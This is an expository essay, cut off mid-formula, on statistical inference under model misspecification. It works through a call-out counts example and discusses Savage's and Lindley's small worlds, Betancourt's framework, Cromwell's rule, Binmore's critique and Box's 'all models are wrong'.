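# Small Worlds and Wrong Models: Statistical Inference When the Truth Lies Outside the Model

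## What a statistical model is, and what it means for the truth to lie outside it

Statistical inference is learning from data about the process that produced them. Statisticians represent that process by a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible result. Nobody knows the real distribution in advance, so an analyst chooses a family of candidates, usually one with a convenient mathematical form, and uses the data to pick one or to spread belief over several. This family is the statistical model. Much of textbook theory assumes that one member of the family is the real distribution. If none is, the model is misspecified, and many statisticians expect this to be the case in most applied work. The study of misspecification concerns what estimates, probabilities and predictions then mean, and how far people can rely on them.

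### The space of distributions

A distribution for one roll of a die is a list of six nonnegative numbers that add up to one. The space of all distributions is the set of all such lists. *Chapter 3 Statistical models*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Bath, describes making a model as ruling out many of these distributions. An analyst might, for example, keep only the lists in which a six has some probability θ and the other five faces share the rest equally. Those lists form a line through a five-dimensional space. A real die with extra weight behind the one, which makes a six more likely and a one less likely, has a distribution off that line, so no value of θ matches it.

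Let P be the space of all probability distributions over the possible observations. The true data-generating process, p, is one point in P. A model M is a subset of P whose members are labeled by a parameter θ, and q_θ(y) is the probability of observation y under member θ. (For continuous measurements, probability densities replace probabilities.) Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) calls a model well-specified if it contains the true distribution and misspecified if it does not. Parametric models need only a finite list of numbers to label each member. Nonparametric models use an infinite-dimensional label, such as an arbitrary curve, and cover far more of P, but they can also leave p out.

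Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, use "model" for a single member of a family, and note that the statistician George Box meant a whole family when he called all models wrong. The difference matters because nearly every member of a well-specified family is wrong too, whereas a family is misspecified only if every member is wrong.

### The counts example

Suppose that a maintenance firm records how many call-outs it receives in a week from each of many buildings. Every building has its own underlying rate, and the rates vary across buildings with mean 4 and variance 8, following a gamma distribution (a standard distribution for positive quantities). For a building with a known rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for events that occur independently at a constant rate. The count from a building chosen at random then follows a negative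 binomial distribution with mean 4 and "size" 2, a parameter that governs the spread:

p(k) = (k+1)(1/9)(2/3)^k, for k = 0, 1, 2, ...

The probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 call-outs are about 0.111, 0.148, 0.148, 0.132 and 0.110, and about 7.5 percent of buildings have ten or more. The variance is 12, of which 4 comes from Poisson scatter within buildings and 8 from differences between them.

An analyst who knows none of this receives only the counts, and considers two models. The first is the Poisson family,

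q_λ(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

which amounts to treating all the buildings as if they shared one rate λ. In every Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so a member with mean 4 has variance 4. The other model is the geometric family,

q_θ(k) = θ(1−θ)^k

in which each probability is a fixed fraction of the one before. Zero is therefore always the most probable count, and a member with mean m has variance m + m², which comes to 20 when the mean is 4. The true process belongs to neither family. Its variance is three times its mean, which rules out every Poisson distribution, and its probabilities rise from zero call-outs to one before they fall, which rules out every geometric distribution. At the correct mean, the Poisson member is too narrow and the geometric member too wide.

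### Inference inside a small world

Michael Betancourt (2015), in *A Unified Treatment of Predictive Model Comparison*, built the possibility of misspecification into the foundations of inference. He starts from a single, unchanging probability distribution that generates the measurements. Inference would ideally identify that distribution from among all the distributions in P. Exploring all of P is unmanageable, so an analyst first has to select a subset, which Betancourt calls a small world, borrowing a phrase from the statistician Dennis Lindley. He explicitly does not assume that the small world contains the true process. He therefore judges a procedure by "how well it can approximate the latent data generating process" rather than by whether it can find that process exactly.

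This thesis allows for a small world that contains p, but Betancourt does not rely on having one. He also claims that small worlds rarely or never contain p, which is his version of Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful.

It is more common to assume, as *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) states, that one of the distributions in the model produced the data. An exhaustive search of M would then find p, given enough data to tell the members of M apart, but if p lies outside M, no search of M can find it, however large the sample. In *Calibrating Model-Based Inferences and Decisions* (2018), Betancourt set model builders the more modest aim of including distributions that resemble the true one closely enough for the precision of the measurement at hand. He still teaches this view, and his 2026 course slides, *Probabilistic Modeling*, present a model as a collection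 of candidate approximations, good or bad.

Betancourt restricts the search for a practical reason, but there is also a mathematical one. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) contains a short proof that no confidence interval for a mean can be useful if every distribution is allowed. Suppose a sample of 100 values is all zeros. A distribution that gives zero with probability 0.9931, and otherwise a single enormous value, produces such a sample half the time. Its mean depends on the unseen value. If that value is 145,000, the mean is about 1,000, and other choices can put the mean anywhere. Whatever finite interval the analyst reports after a hundred zeros, some distribution of this kind has its mean outside the interval, and for that distribution the method fails at least half the time. No such method can therefore guarantee 90 percent confidence across all of P. The analyst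 has to exclude some distributions, for instance by limiting how large the values can be.

Some useful guarantees require much weaker restrictions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a method that fits any predictive rule to half the data, measures the rule's errors on the other half, and places a margin around the next prediction wide enough to have covered roughly 90 percent of those errors. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the resulting interval contains the next observation with probability at least 90 percent, whatever the distribution and however bad the rule. A bad rule only makes the intervals wider, and they can even be infinite. So Betancourt's "must" applies to identifying p, not to everything worth learning from data. Independence is still a restriction, since it excludes most of the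 distributions that a whole sequence of observations could have. Choosing a rule also brings back a small world because, as Müller and colleagues observe, any specific method of analysis limits the functions it can produce, openly in linear regression and less visibly in the architecture of a neural network.

All of this assumes that p exists. Betancourt takes no position on whether it is a feature of the world or a summary of someone's knowledge. Christian Hennig objects to the question in *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020). He argues that asking whether a mathematical model is true in reality is a category error, because models are tools for thinking and differ in kind from what they describe. If he is right, "the truth lies outside the model" is a statement within a larger piece of mathematics in which one distribution is treated as the truth, as in the counts example.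 The statement is still useful because it lets people work out how a method behaves when its assumptions fail, but it does not establish that call-outs in any real city have a true distribution.

A model can also be wrong while p lies inside it. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, separate statistical misspecification, where no member of the model matches the distribution of the data, from econometric misspecification, where the model links that distribution to the wrong value of the quantity of interest. Suppose researchers believe doses of a treatment were assigned at random, but people on one side of the median in responsiveness always received a dose of zero. The data then look exactly like those from a randomized study of people who all respond like the half that was treated. The statistical model fits perfectly, but the estimate of the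 average response is wrong. In their scheme, statistical misspecification always implies econometric misspecification, but this case shows that the converse is false. "Misspecified" on its own usually means statistically misspecified.

### From a model to a prediction

The likelihood connects a model to data. It is the probability that each member gives to the data that actually arrived:

L(θ) = q_θ(y), with y fixed and θ varying

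For independent observations, the likelihood is the product of their separate probabilities. Betancourt notes that many applied fields use "likelihood" for the whole family of distributions, whereas statisticians reserve it for this function of the parameter.

Frequentist inference allows probabilities only for repeatable events such as measurements, so it gives none to the members of a model. A frequentist who wants a prediction selects one member, often the one with the highest likelihood, and predicts with that. Bayesian inference puts probabilities on the members as well. The prior w(θ) holds these probabilities before the data are in, and Bayes' rule turns them into the posterior:

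w(θ | y) = w(θ) q_θ(y) / Σ w(θ′) q_θ′(y)

where the sum runs over all members θ′ and becomes an integral when the parameter is continuous. The predictive distribution for a new observation z averages the members, with the posterior probabilities as weights:

q(z | y) = Σ w(θ | y) q_θ(z)

Replacing the posterior by the prior in this formula gives the prior predictive distribution, a forecast made before any data.

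Suppose the analyst in the counts example allows only two Poisson distributions, with rates 2 and 4, gives each a prior probability of one half, and then sees a count of 6. The likelihoods are 0.012 and 0.104, so the posterior probability of rate 4 is 0.90. The predictive probability that the next building reports no call-outs is then 0.030, compared with 0.111 under the true process.

A Bayesian prediction can fall outside the small world because it averages over the model's distributions, and an average of different Poisson distributions is not Poisson. Betancourt writes that no predictive distribution can match p exactly when p is outside the small world, but there are exceptions for a single observation. If the prior for λ matches the distribution of real rates across buildings, the prior predictive distribution for one count is exactly the negative binomial above. The joint prediction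 for a group of buildings does not match, because the model assumes they all share one λ.

Two more quantities measure how good a prediction is. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what then happened, log q(z), and higher is better. In the reduced example the score is −1.69 if the next count is 4 and −3.49 if it is 0 (in natural logarithms, as throughout). The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average loss in log score from predicting with q when p is true:

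KL(p, q) = Σ p(z) log [p(z) / q(z)]

The divergence is zero only if q and p are the same distribution, and it is infinite if q gives probability zero to something that can happen. The order of the two distributions matters. Predicting heads with probability 0.8 for a fair coin gives a divergence of 0.223 per toss, while predicting 0.5 for a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time gives 0.193. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) writes the divergence as the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q(z) under the true process, minus the entropy of p, which does not depend on q. Lowering the average log loss therefore brings q closer to p in this sense, even if q can never equal p. The nearest member of a model is the one with the smallest divergence from p, and Betancourt bases his scores for comparing predictions on the same quantity.

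### Misfit and overfit

A prediction can miss p for two reasons. Betancourt uses "misfit" for the case where p is not in the small world, and "overfit" for the case where an inference follows accidental features of the sample, which can happen even when p is in the small world. He illustrates both with twelve points scattered around a curve. In the misfit example, the curve is a quartic polynomial but the model allows only a flat line, so no setting of the model reproduces the bends. In the overfit example, the curve is a flat line and the model allows any quartic. The model contains the truth, as the quartic whose coefficients are all zero except the constant term, but the fitted curve bends to follow the noise and so predicts less accurately.

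In the counts example, the Poisson and geometric models are misspecified. An analyst who used the whole negative binomial family, with both mean and size unknown, would have a well-specified model. With only ten buildings, though, the estimated size could easily be far from the true value of 2.

Overfitting and misspecification also have different remedies. More data will usually shrink the error from overfitting, but it does not change the gap between p and the nearest member of the model. Müller and colleagues therefore advise someone dissatisfied with a fitted rule to gather more data if a much better rule exists in the same class, and to change to a richer class if the rule is already close to the best in its class. However, a richer class needs more data before anyone can find its good members, so with a small sample, a misspecified model with one parameter can predict better than a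 well-specified model with many.

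## Small worlds in Savage and Lindley

Betancourt took the phrase "small world" from Lindley, but the American statistician Leonard Savage (1972) had already used it in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Savage meant the limited problems that people carve out of a much larger one when they make decisions. Savage, Lindley and Betancourt do not all mean the same thing by the phrase, and whether a small world can leave out the truth depends on which meaning is used.

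### Savage's small and grand worlds

Savage wanted a theory of how a person should decide under uncertainty. In his terms, a state is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and can break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. There are two states, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and no omelet if it is rotten. A cook who is unsure whether one bad egg ruins an omelet can split the two states into four.

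Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, they behave as if they assigned a probability to every event and a numerical value, or utility, to every consequence, and chose the act with the highest average utility. These personal probabilities describe the person's own uncertainty and need not match any long-run frequency.

The theory treats a whole plan as a single act. The cook has to choose now between "break it into the bowl, and if that fails have toast" and "break it into the bowl, and if that fails go to a restaurant". Savage summed this up as "Look before you leap", and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken to its limit, looking before leaping would mean considering every possible policy for the rest of one's life, under every possible state of the universe, and choosing one today. Savage called this "utterly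 ridiculous", because nobody could come close to doing it. People cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. But they can look before they leap if they confine their attention to a small enough world. Savage could not state general rules for choosing such a world, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

A small world in this sense is a coarse description of a larger one, which Savage called the grand world. Suppose one egg in a dozen is brown. If each egg is either good or rotten, the dozen has 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the brown egg can use a world with two states, "the brown egg is good" and "the brown egg is rotten", each of which groups together 2,048 states of the larger world. Savage stressed that the smaller world neglects distinctions between states but does not leave any states out. Whatever the condition of the twelve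 eggs, it falls into one of the two groups. He allowed that a person might also drop states that seem virtually impossible, but treated that as a separate operation.

### When small-world probabilities disagree with the grand world

Grouping states makes the consequences coarser as well. Savage describes Jones, who is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. The value of the convertible to Jones depends on whether he gets the long vacation in a warm place that he hopes for, whether illness in the family leaves him short of money, and much else. Owning the convertible may therefore be a definite outcome in the small world, but in the grand world it is an act with uncertain results.

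This can distort probabilities. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer and a wet one are equally likely. The convertible is worth 3 units of utility to him in a sunny summer and 1 in a wet one, and winning nothing is worth 0. A ticket that wins the car if the summer is sunny is then worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while a ticket that wins it if the summer is wet is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An observer who assumed the car had one fixed value would conclude that Jones considers sun three times as likely as rain, with a probability of 0.75. A comparison with an ordinary lottery would seem to confirm this. The car is worth 2 on average, so a ticket that wins it on 75 of 100 equally likely numbers is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, the same as the ticket on sun.

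Savage derived the general formula. Let g and h be two small-world consequences, with h better than g on average, and let B be a small-world event. The person's preferences within the small world then imply the probability

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where P is the person's grand-world probability and E is an average taken with P. The two probabilities agree only if the average advantage of h over g is the same when B happens as it is overall. For Jones the formula gives 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75.

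Savage's own illustration is a square with sides of length 1. A grand-world state is a point (x, y) in the square, and regions of equal area are equally probable. The small world records only x. The prizes are nothing and various multiples of one positive function h(x, y). This small world satisfies all seven postulates, but its probabilities have the density

q(x) = ∫ h(x, y) dy / ∫∫ h(x, y) dx dy

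which is uniform only if h, averaged over y, is the same for every x. If h(x, y) = x + 0.5, for example, the left half of the square has probability 0.375 in the small world and 0.5 in the grand world.

Savage called a small world a microcosm if its probabilities and utilities agree with those of the grand world, and a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies the postulates but may not agree. A person inside a pseudo-microcosm may have no way to notice the disagreement, though adding another prize sometimes exposes it. Suppose that Jones could also win a sedan worth 0.5 to him in any weather. He would rather bet on sun than on 60 of the 100 lottery numbers if the prize is the convertible (1.5 against 1.2), but would rather bet on the numbers if it is the sedan (0.3 against 0.25). This violates the postulate that the choice of which event to bet on should not depend on the prize. No such reversal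 occurs if the value of every prize varies with the weather in the same proportion, as with the multiples of h in the square.

This error does limited harm, however. Savage showed, somewhat to his surprise, that the utilities always carry over correctly, and that the small-world probabilities and utilities together rank the available acts just as the grand world does. Jones therefore picks the right ticket. He goes wrong only if he uses the 0.75 as a forecast in another problem, for instance to plan an outdoor wedding. That is still a real limitation, since much of a probability's usefulness comes from applying it to other problems. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but he could not find a workable test that avoided taking the grand world "much too seriously", and he called this "ground for caution". He felt confident about lotteries, because the numbers drawn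 normally have no bearing on what a car is worth to the winner.

### Lindley's small worlds

Lindley, a British statistician who had worked with Savage, agreed with him that personal probability is the right way to describe uncertainty. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, made coherence the central requirement, meaning that a set of probability statements must jointly obey the rules of probability. In one of his examples, a person gives data A probability 0.7 if hypothesis B is true and 0.4 if B is false, and plans to give B probability 0.5 after seeing A. These numbers imply a prior probability for B of about 0.36, which should fall to 0.22 if A does not occur. Someone who plans to give B probability 0.3 in that case is incoherent, although none of the four numbers looks odd on its own.

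Coherence applies to all of a person's beliefs at once, so Lindley's ideal is a single model of everything, which nobody can build. In *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, Lindley (1990) wrote that people instead select the issues that seem relevant, include only some of the data, and model their beliefs within the resulting small world. What they say there may be incoherent from a wider perspective, much as Jones's apparent 0.75 conflicts with his belief that sun and rain are equally likely. Lindley advised making the small world as large as computing power allows and considering what might happen if one enlarged it further with more data or parameters.

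Lindley's example of a world that is too small is the English practice of publishing league tables that rank schools by examination results alone. He reports that many people want the tables to account for other things, such as how well pupils were doing when they entered the school. Invented numbers show why entry levels could matter. At school A, 90 percent of pupils who were strong on entry pass their exams, as do 60 percent of those who were weak. At school B, the figures are 85 and 50 percent. School A does better with both groups, but only a fifth of its pupils were strong on entry, compared with four fifths at school B. The overall pass rates are therefore 66 percent at A and 78 percent at B, so the league table ranks B first. The table is accurate, since a pupil picked at random from B is more likely to have passed. But parents who use it to decide where their child would do better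 may choose the wrong school, and nobody can see the mistake without information about entry.

Some critics believed that a Bayesian who finds a small world inadequate has to abandon it and start again. Lindley answered that they had overlooked the conditional nature of probability. Suppose an analyst uses a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean θ and variance α. Written out in full, the analyst's statement is

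p(x | θ, α, N, K)

where K is background knowledge and N is the supposition that the distribution is normal. If outliers appear, the analyst can change to Student's t distribution, a family of bell-shaped curves with an additional parameter ν, called the degrees of freedom. Small values of ν make extreme observations more common, and as ν grows the curve approaches the normal. The normal model is therefore the t model with ν = ∞. The earlier statements remain correct as statements about one part of the larger model, so the analyst has nothing to retract.

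The counts example has the same structure. In the negative binomial family, the geometric distributions have size 1, the true process has size 2, and the Poisson distributions are the limit as the size goes to infinity. An analyst who starts with the Poisson model makes statements conditional on an infinite size, and can enlarge the small world by letting the size vary. The larger model contains the true process, but the analyst could not have known this when choosing it.

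The way to embed a model is not always obvious. One analyst may treat x as normal and another may treat log x as normal. Lindley suggests using a series of transformations that includes both x and log x, following George Box and David Cox. If no such series is available, the analyst can form a mixture, which gives one model probability γ and the other 1 − γ, and use the data to update γ. Suppose an analyst in the counts example has settled on a mean of 4 and gives probability 0.9 to the Poisson model and 0.1 to the geometric. A building then reports 12 call-outs. This count has probability 0.0006 under the Poisson model and 0.0137 under the geometric, so γ falls from 0.9 to 0.30. The mixture lets the analyst discover that the Poisson model is doubtful, but it still does not contain the true process, which is neither Poisson nor geometric.

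### Two senses of "small world"

Savage's small world groups states together, so the true state always falls into one of the groups, but states in the same group may differ in ways that matter. Betancourt's small world is a subset of the possible data-generating processes, so the true process can lie outside it.

This is easy to miss because most analyses involve both. In the counts example, the analyst knows only the number of call-outs from each building, not its age, tenants or boiler. This coarse description is a small world in Savage's sense. It excludes nothing, because the counts still have a true distribution, the negative binomial. The analyst then assumes that the counts follow a Poisson distribution with one shared rate, which is a small world in Betancourt's sense and excludes the true process. The coarse description contributes to the misfit, because a Poisson distribution fails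 only when buildings with different rates are lumped together.

Savage's states are facts about the world, not probability distributions, so Betancourt's kind of exclusion has to be translated into his terms. The Poisson model gives a positive probability to every possible record of counts from any finite number of buildings, so it does not rule out any data that the firm could collect. But in an endless series of buildings, the true process would make the proportion of buildings with each count converge to its negative binomial probability. No Poisson distribution has these proportions, so the model gives probability zero to the whole set of states in which they occur. Betancourt's restriction is therefore much closer to dropping states that seem virtually impossible, which Savage kept separate from grouping states, than it is to grouping.

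Lindley used "small world" in both ways. The league tables omit a relevant quantity, as in Savage, while the normal model allows too few distributions, as in Betancourt. But Lindley could not describe the normal model's problem as Betancourt does, because he considered it "unsound to refer to the true model". For him, a model includes the prior as well as the distribution of the data, and describes a relationship between a person and the world. He excused talk of a true model only where most people agree on one, as with the joint normal distribution for the heights of fathers and sons.

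A small world of Lindley's kind can still fail to capture what the person understands about reality, and it may then predict badly. Predictions can be checked against later observations, whereas usually nobody learns the value of a parameter. Lindley therefore recommended scoring models by the probabilities they gave to later observations. He and Betancourt are close in practice here, but they would disagree about a model that everyone accepts and that is badly wrong about call-outs nobody has yet recorded. By Betancourt's definition the model is already misspecified, while on Lindley's account nobody has grounds for calling it wrong until someone thinks of a better one or its predictions start to fail.

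### Cromwell's rule

One of Lindley's own principles seems to forbid small worlds that exclude possibilities. He called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule allows p(A | B) = 1 only if A follows logically from B, so it allows a probability of zero only for what B logically rules out. The reason for the rule is that, under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero keeps a posterior probability of zero whatever the data. The Poisson model gives probability zero to every other distribution, even though logic does not require call-outs to follow a Poisson distribution.

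Lindley's treatment of conditional probability allows an analyst to work within a model without breaking the rule. In p(A | B), B can be something the person knows or merely supposes, and Lindley saw no need for different notation. Let M be the supposition that the Poisson model holds. Then p(M | M, K) = 1 is permissible, because M follows from M. The rule forbids p(M | K) = 1, which the analyst has not asserted.

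This removes the contradiction, but it makes every result conditional on M. A firm deciding how many repair crews to hire needs the unconditional probability of a busy week:

p(y | K) = p(y | M, K) p(M | K) + p(y | not M, K) p(not M | K)

The last term requires a prediction for the case in which M is false, and the small world does not provide one. Suppose that under M the counts are Poisson with mean 4, and the analyst gives M a probability of 0.95. If M holds, the probability that a building has 12 or more call-outs is 0.0009. Without a model for the remaining 5 percent, the analyst can conclude only that the unconditional probability is between 0.0009 and 0.051. Under the true process it is 0.039. A small doubt about the model can affect the probability of a rare event like this one far more than any calculation within the model.

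Bayes' rule, applied within M, also cannot show when to give M up. Someone has to notice a problem and think of an alternative. Lindley accepted that model building cannot be as systematic as calculation, and gave an example of how it might go. A person studying a sequence of zeros and ones assumes that their order carries no information, but then sees a few long runs. The person wonders whether each digit depends on the one before and looks for reasons why it might. After finding some, the person considers how probable this idea would have seemed without the data. If the ones had appeared only at prime-numbered positions, the person would find no reason for the pattern and would accept it as a coincidence.

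This is sensible, but it means reconstructing the prior probability after the evidence has suggested the hypothesis. Lindley warned that choosing a model after inspecting the data can produce spurious precision, and said that one remedy would be to construct a larger model before looking at the data.

Lindley pointed out that θ can label all the distributions on the real line, not just those in some convenient family. Even a model that large, which might seem to need no suppositions, cannot satisfy Cromwell's rule literally, and neither can much smaller ones. If an analyst spreads probability smoothly over the degrees of freedom in the t model, every exact value gets probability zero, including ν = ∞. The normal distribution, which is logically possible, then has probability zero in the model meant to accommodate it. The analyst can fix this by giving positive probability to the normal case,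 but cannot do the same for every point on a continuous scale. For continuous quantities, the most anyone can require is that no range of values receives probability zero.

### Whether Bayesian theory holds in large worlds

The economist Ken Binmore (2017) argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Bayesians have forgotten the limits of their own theory. He writes that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world, whereas modern Bayesians treat it as the rational way to make any choice. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore uses Savage's proverbs to define a small world as one where a person can always look before leaping, and a large world as one with some bridges that nobody can cross before reaching them. He concludes that a general account of rational decisions under uncertainty has to go beyond Bayesian theory.

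*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* illustrates the contrast with two manufacturers. One wants to package 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible and can use geometry to find the optimal design. The other is designing an aircraft's flight control system, and the operating conditions are so complex and uncertain that an optimal design may not exist.

The objection threatens the case for coherence. People who have considered every possible observation in advance have good reason to stick to their plans for revising their beliefs, since they could already have corrected any plan they disliked. But it is unclear why people should stick to a plan when something happens that it did not cover. Suppose the maintenance firm finds that half its call-outs involve a single faulty model of boiler. An analyst whose small world contains only λ cannot express this discovery by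 revising the probabilities of different values of λ.

Savage's text supports Binmore only in part. Savage applied the phrase "utterly ridiculous" to planning one's whole life in complete detail, because the task is far beyond human ability. He did not say that grand-world probabilities are meaningless, and he needed them to define a satisfactory small world. But he also said he spoke of the grand world "tongue in cheek", so it is hard to attribute a firm view to him. People still argue over the proverbs. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) quotes them to frame the issue, as Savage's son answers a long critique of the axiomatic approach by John Kay and Mervyn King.

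A Bayesian can reply that an ideal may be correct even if nobody can reach it. Lindley assumed only that it is reasonable to want to measure one's uncertainty, not that one always can. He noted that people who do not know how to measure the distance to the moon still believe that there is such a distance. The comparison is least convincing for possibilities that have never occurred to people, which is where Binmore's objection is strongest. The moon is at some distance whether or not anyone thinks about it, but it is doubtful that people have any degree of belief in something they have never thought of.

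Another reply is to leave room for the unforeseen. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) accepts that people in a large world cannot anticipate everything relevant, and examines ways of learning that remain open to new concepts. After n observations, one simple rule of this type gives probability 1/(n+1) to the next observation being of a new kind, and k/(n+1) to its being of a kind already seen k times. If 33 of the firm's 99 call-outs have been for heating, the rule gives probability 0.33 to heating as the next fault and 0.01 to a new kind of fault. These probabilities are coherent, and the firm does not have to list the possible faults beforehand. However, the rule assumes that the order of past faults is irrelevant and that the firm will recognize a new kind of fault. It also does not estimate how expensive the new fault would be, which the firm would need to know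 to prepare for it.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, made a more modest claim for the theory. He regarded small worlds as frameworks people construct to judge probabilities and utilities. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be convincing. If Shafer is right, no sharp boundary separates the worlds in which Bayesian theory holds from those in which it fails. A firm deciding how many crews to hire is in a position fairly close to the gambler's if it has years of records from similar buildings. The analogy is much weaker if the firm is about to take on a type of building it has never serviced.

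## What Box meant by "all models are wrong"

Lindley wanted small worlds to be as large as possible, because anything an analyst leaves out may matter. George Box, a British statistician who began his career in the chemical industry, assumed that every model leaves something out and asked which omissions do harm. Most people know his answer only as the maxim "all models are wrong, but some are useful". Box concluded from it that analysts should keep models simple and worry only about the errors that matter.

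### The maxim from 1976 to 1987

Box first published the phrase "all models are wrong" in *Science and Statistics* (1976), although the idea is older, according to EPFL's history of the phrase. He described science as a repeated exchange between theory and practice, in which an investigator proposes a simple model, compares it with data, finds out where it fails and revises it. SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces the phrase through his later work and quotes his reasoning that, because all models are wrong, a scientist cannot reach a correct one by "excessive elaboration" and should look for an economical description instead. He thought overelaboration was often "the mark of mediocrity". He also wanted scientists to worry about serious errors rather than minor ones: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad."

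The words "but some are useful" came two years later, in a talk at a US Army workshop. In the published version, Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, used the whole maxim as a heading and illustrated it with the ideal gas law,

PV = RT

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys the law exactly. But it is often a good approximation, and its form comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box therefore saw no need to ask whether it is true. If "truth" means the whole truth, the answer is no, and the only question of interest is "Is the model illuminating and useful?"

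Box and Norman Draper returned to the maxim in *Empirical Model-Building and Response Surfaces* (1987), a book about fitting polynomials to unknown curves. They had no great objection to using a polynomial as an approximation, since all models are approximations, as long as people remember this. They wrote that the practical question is how wrong models "have to be to not be useful" (reprinted in Today in Science History).

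Whether a wrong model is useful depends on what it is used for. In the counts example, a firm budgeting for the total number of call-outs needs only the mean, which the Poisson model estimates correctly. But a Poisson distribution with mean 4 implies that 1.8 percent of buildings will report no call-outs in a week, when the true figure is 11.1 percent. A firm using the model to predict how many buildings it can skip would underestimate the number by a factor of about six.

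### Parsimony

Box called a model parsimonious if it has few parameters, and in 1979 he gave a mathematical reason for preferring such models. Suppose an analyst has n measurements, each with an independent random error of variance σ², and fits a model with p parameters by least squares. That means choosing the parameter values that minimize the sum of squared differences between the measurements and the fitted values. The variance of the fitted values, averaged over the n points, is then

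pσ²/n

This is exact for models that are linear in their parameters and approximately right for many others. A model with one parameter might assume that all the measurements have the same mean, and averaging them then cuts the variance to σ²/n. If every measurement has its own parameter, then p = n, the fitted values are the measurements, and the variance is still σ².

Box gives the example of an experimenter who wants to predict the concentration of the liquid leaving a stirred tank from the concentrations that went in. The experimenter could estimate a separate weight for the input at each of many past moments. Someone who knows how mixing works would instead expect an input's influence to fade by a constant fraction at each step, which requires only two parameters. With 100 measurements and 21 separate weights, the average variance would be 0.21σ² for the first model and about 0.02σ²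 for the second.

The formula counts only random error. The two-parameter model also has a systematic error if the influence does not fade at a constant rate. It still gives more accurate fitted values on average if the mean squared systematic error is less than the 0.19σ² reduction in random error. With 10,000 measurements that reduction is only 0.0019σ², so a simplification that is sensible for a small sample can be a mistake for a large one.

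Another of Box's arguments applies at any sample size. If an analyst assumes normal errors, a critic can object that the errors could have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. If the analyst adds a parameter for the tails, the critic can object that the distribution could be skewed. After that, the errors might be correlated over time, the correlation might take a more complicated form, the equation might have the wrong shape, or the analyst might have chosen the wrong inputs. Nobody can allow for everything, so Box advised starting with a simple model, adding the few complications that experience suggests, and then examining the differences between the data and the fitted values for signs of others.

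### Which errors matter

Box thought that statisticians worried too much about whether errors follow a normal distribution and too little about whether they are independent. He supported this with a simulation in 1976 and reprinted the results in 1979. He drew a thousand pairs of ten-observation samples from populations with equal means and tested each pair for a difference in means at the 5 percent level. A test that works as intended should report a difference in about 50 of the thousand pairs, with a standard deviation of about 7.

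Box compared the t test, which assumes independent normal errors, with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the rank order of the observations and does not require normality. He drew observations from normal, flat and highly skewed distributions, first independently and then with a correlation of −0.4 or +0.4 between neighboring observations.

A short calculation shows why the correlation matters so much. If neighbors have correlation ρ and observations further apart are uncorrelated, the variance of the mean of n observations is

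(σ²/n) × [1 + 2ρ(1 − 1/n)]

For n = 10 and ρ = 0.4, this is 1.72 times the variance for independent observations. The sample variance, which the t test uses to estimate how far the means might differ by chance, is also too small, at 0.92σ² on average. The t statistic therefore varies about 1.37 times as widely as it should, and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level has a false positive rate of about 14 percent. With ρ = −0.4, the rate is close to zero.

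The Mann-Whitney test does not solve this problem, because it also assumes independence. Box repeated the tests after randomizing the samples, so that correlated neighbors no longer tended to end up in the same sample. He concluded that physically randomizing the samples protected the significance level much more than the choice of test did.

By comparison, non-normality has little effect on the t test. Box illustrated this with Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants, each with one self-fertilized and one cross-fertilized member. The significance level for the difference in height is 2.485 percent if the errors are normal and 2.388 percent if they have a flat distribution.

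Neglecting correlation also misled people analyzing real data. Box describes a 1969 study by Coen, Gomme and Kendall, who related the Financial Times share index to British car production six quarters earlier and commodity prices seven quarters earlier. Both relationships appeared highly significant, and the three researchers concluded that these figures could predict share prices. Box and Paul Newbold then allowed for correlation between successive errors, and the apparent effects vanished. Using today's share price as the forecast worked much better.

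However, non-normality does matter for tests that compare variances, such as Bartlett's test, which are extremely sensitive to heavy tails. Suppose observations follow a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal. A test for equal variances in two large samples at the 5 percent level then gives a false alarm more than 20 percent of the time.

Darwin's data show that the same departure from normality can be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. It hardly affects the significance level, but it does change the estimated difference in height. In eighths of an inch, the most probable difference is 20.9 under normal errors (the mean), 24 under double exponential errors (the median) and 4 under flat errors (the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences). Box found that the data made the flat distributions implausible. When he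 treated the shape of the distribution as unknown and averaged over the possibilities, the conclusions changed only moderately.

He expressed the general principle as an approximation:

harm ≈ (β − β₀) × dy/dβ

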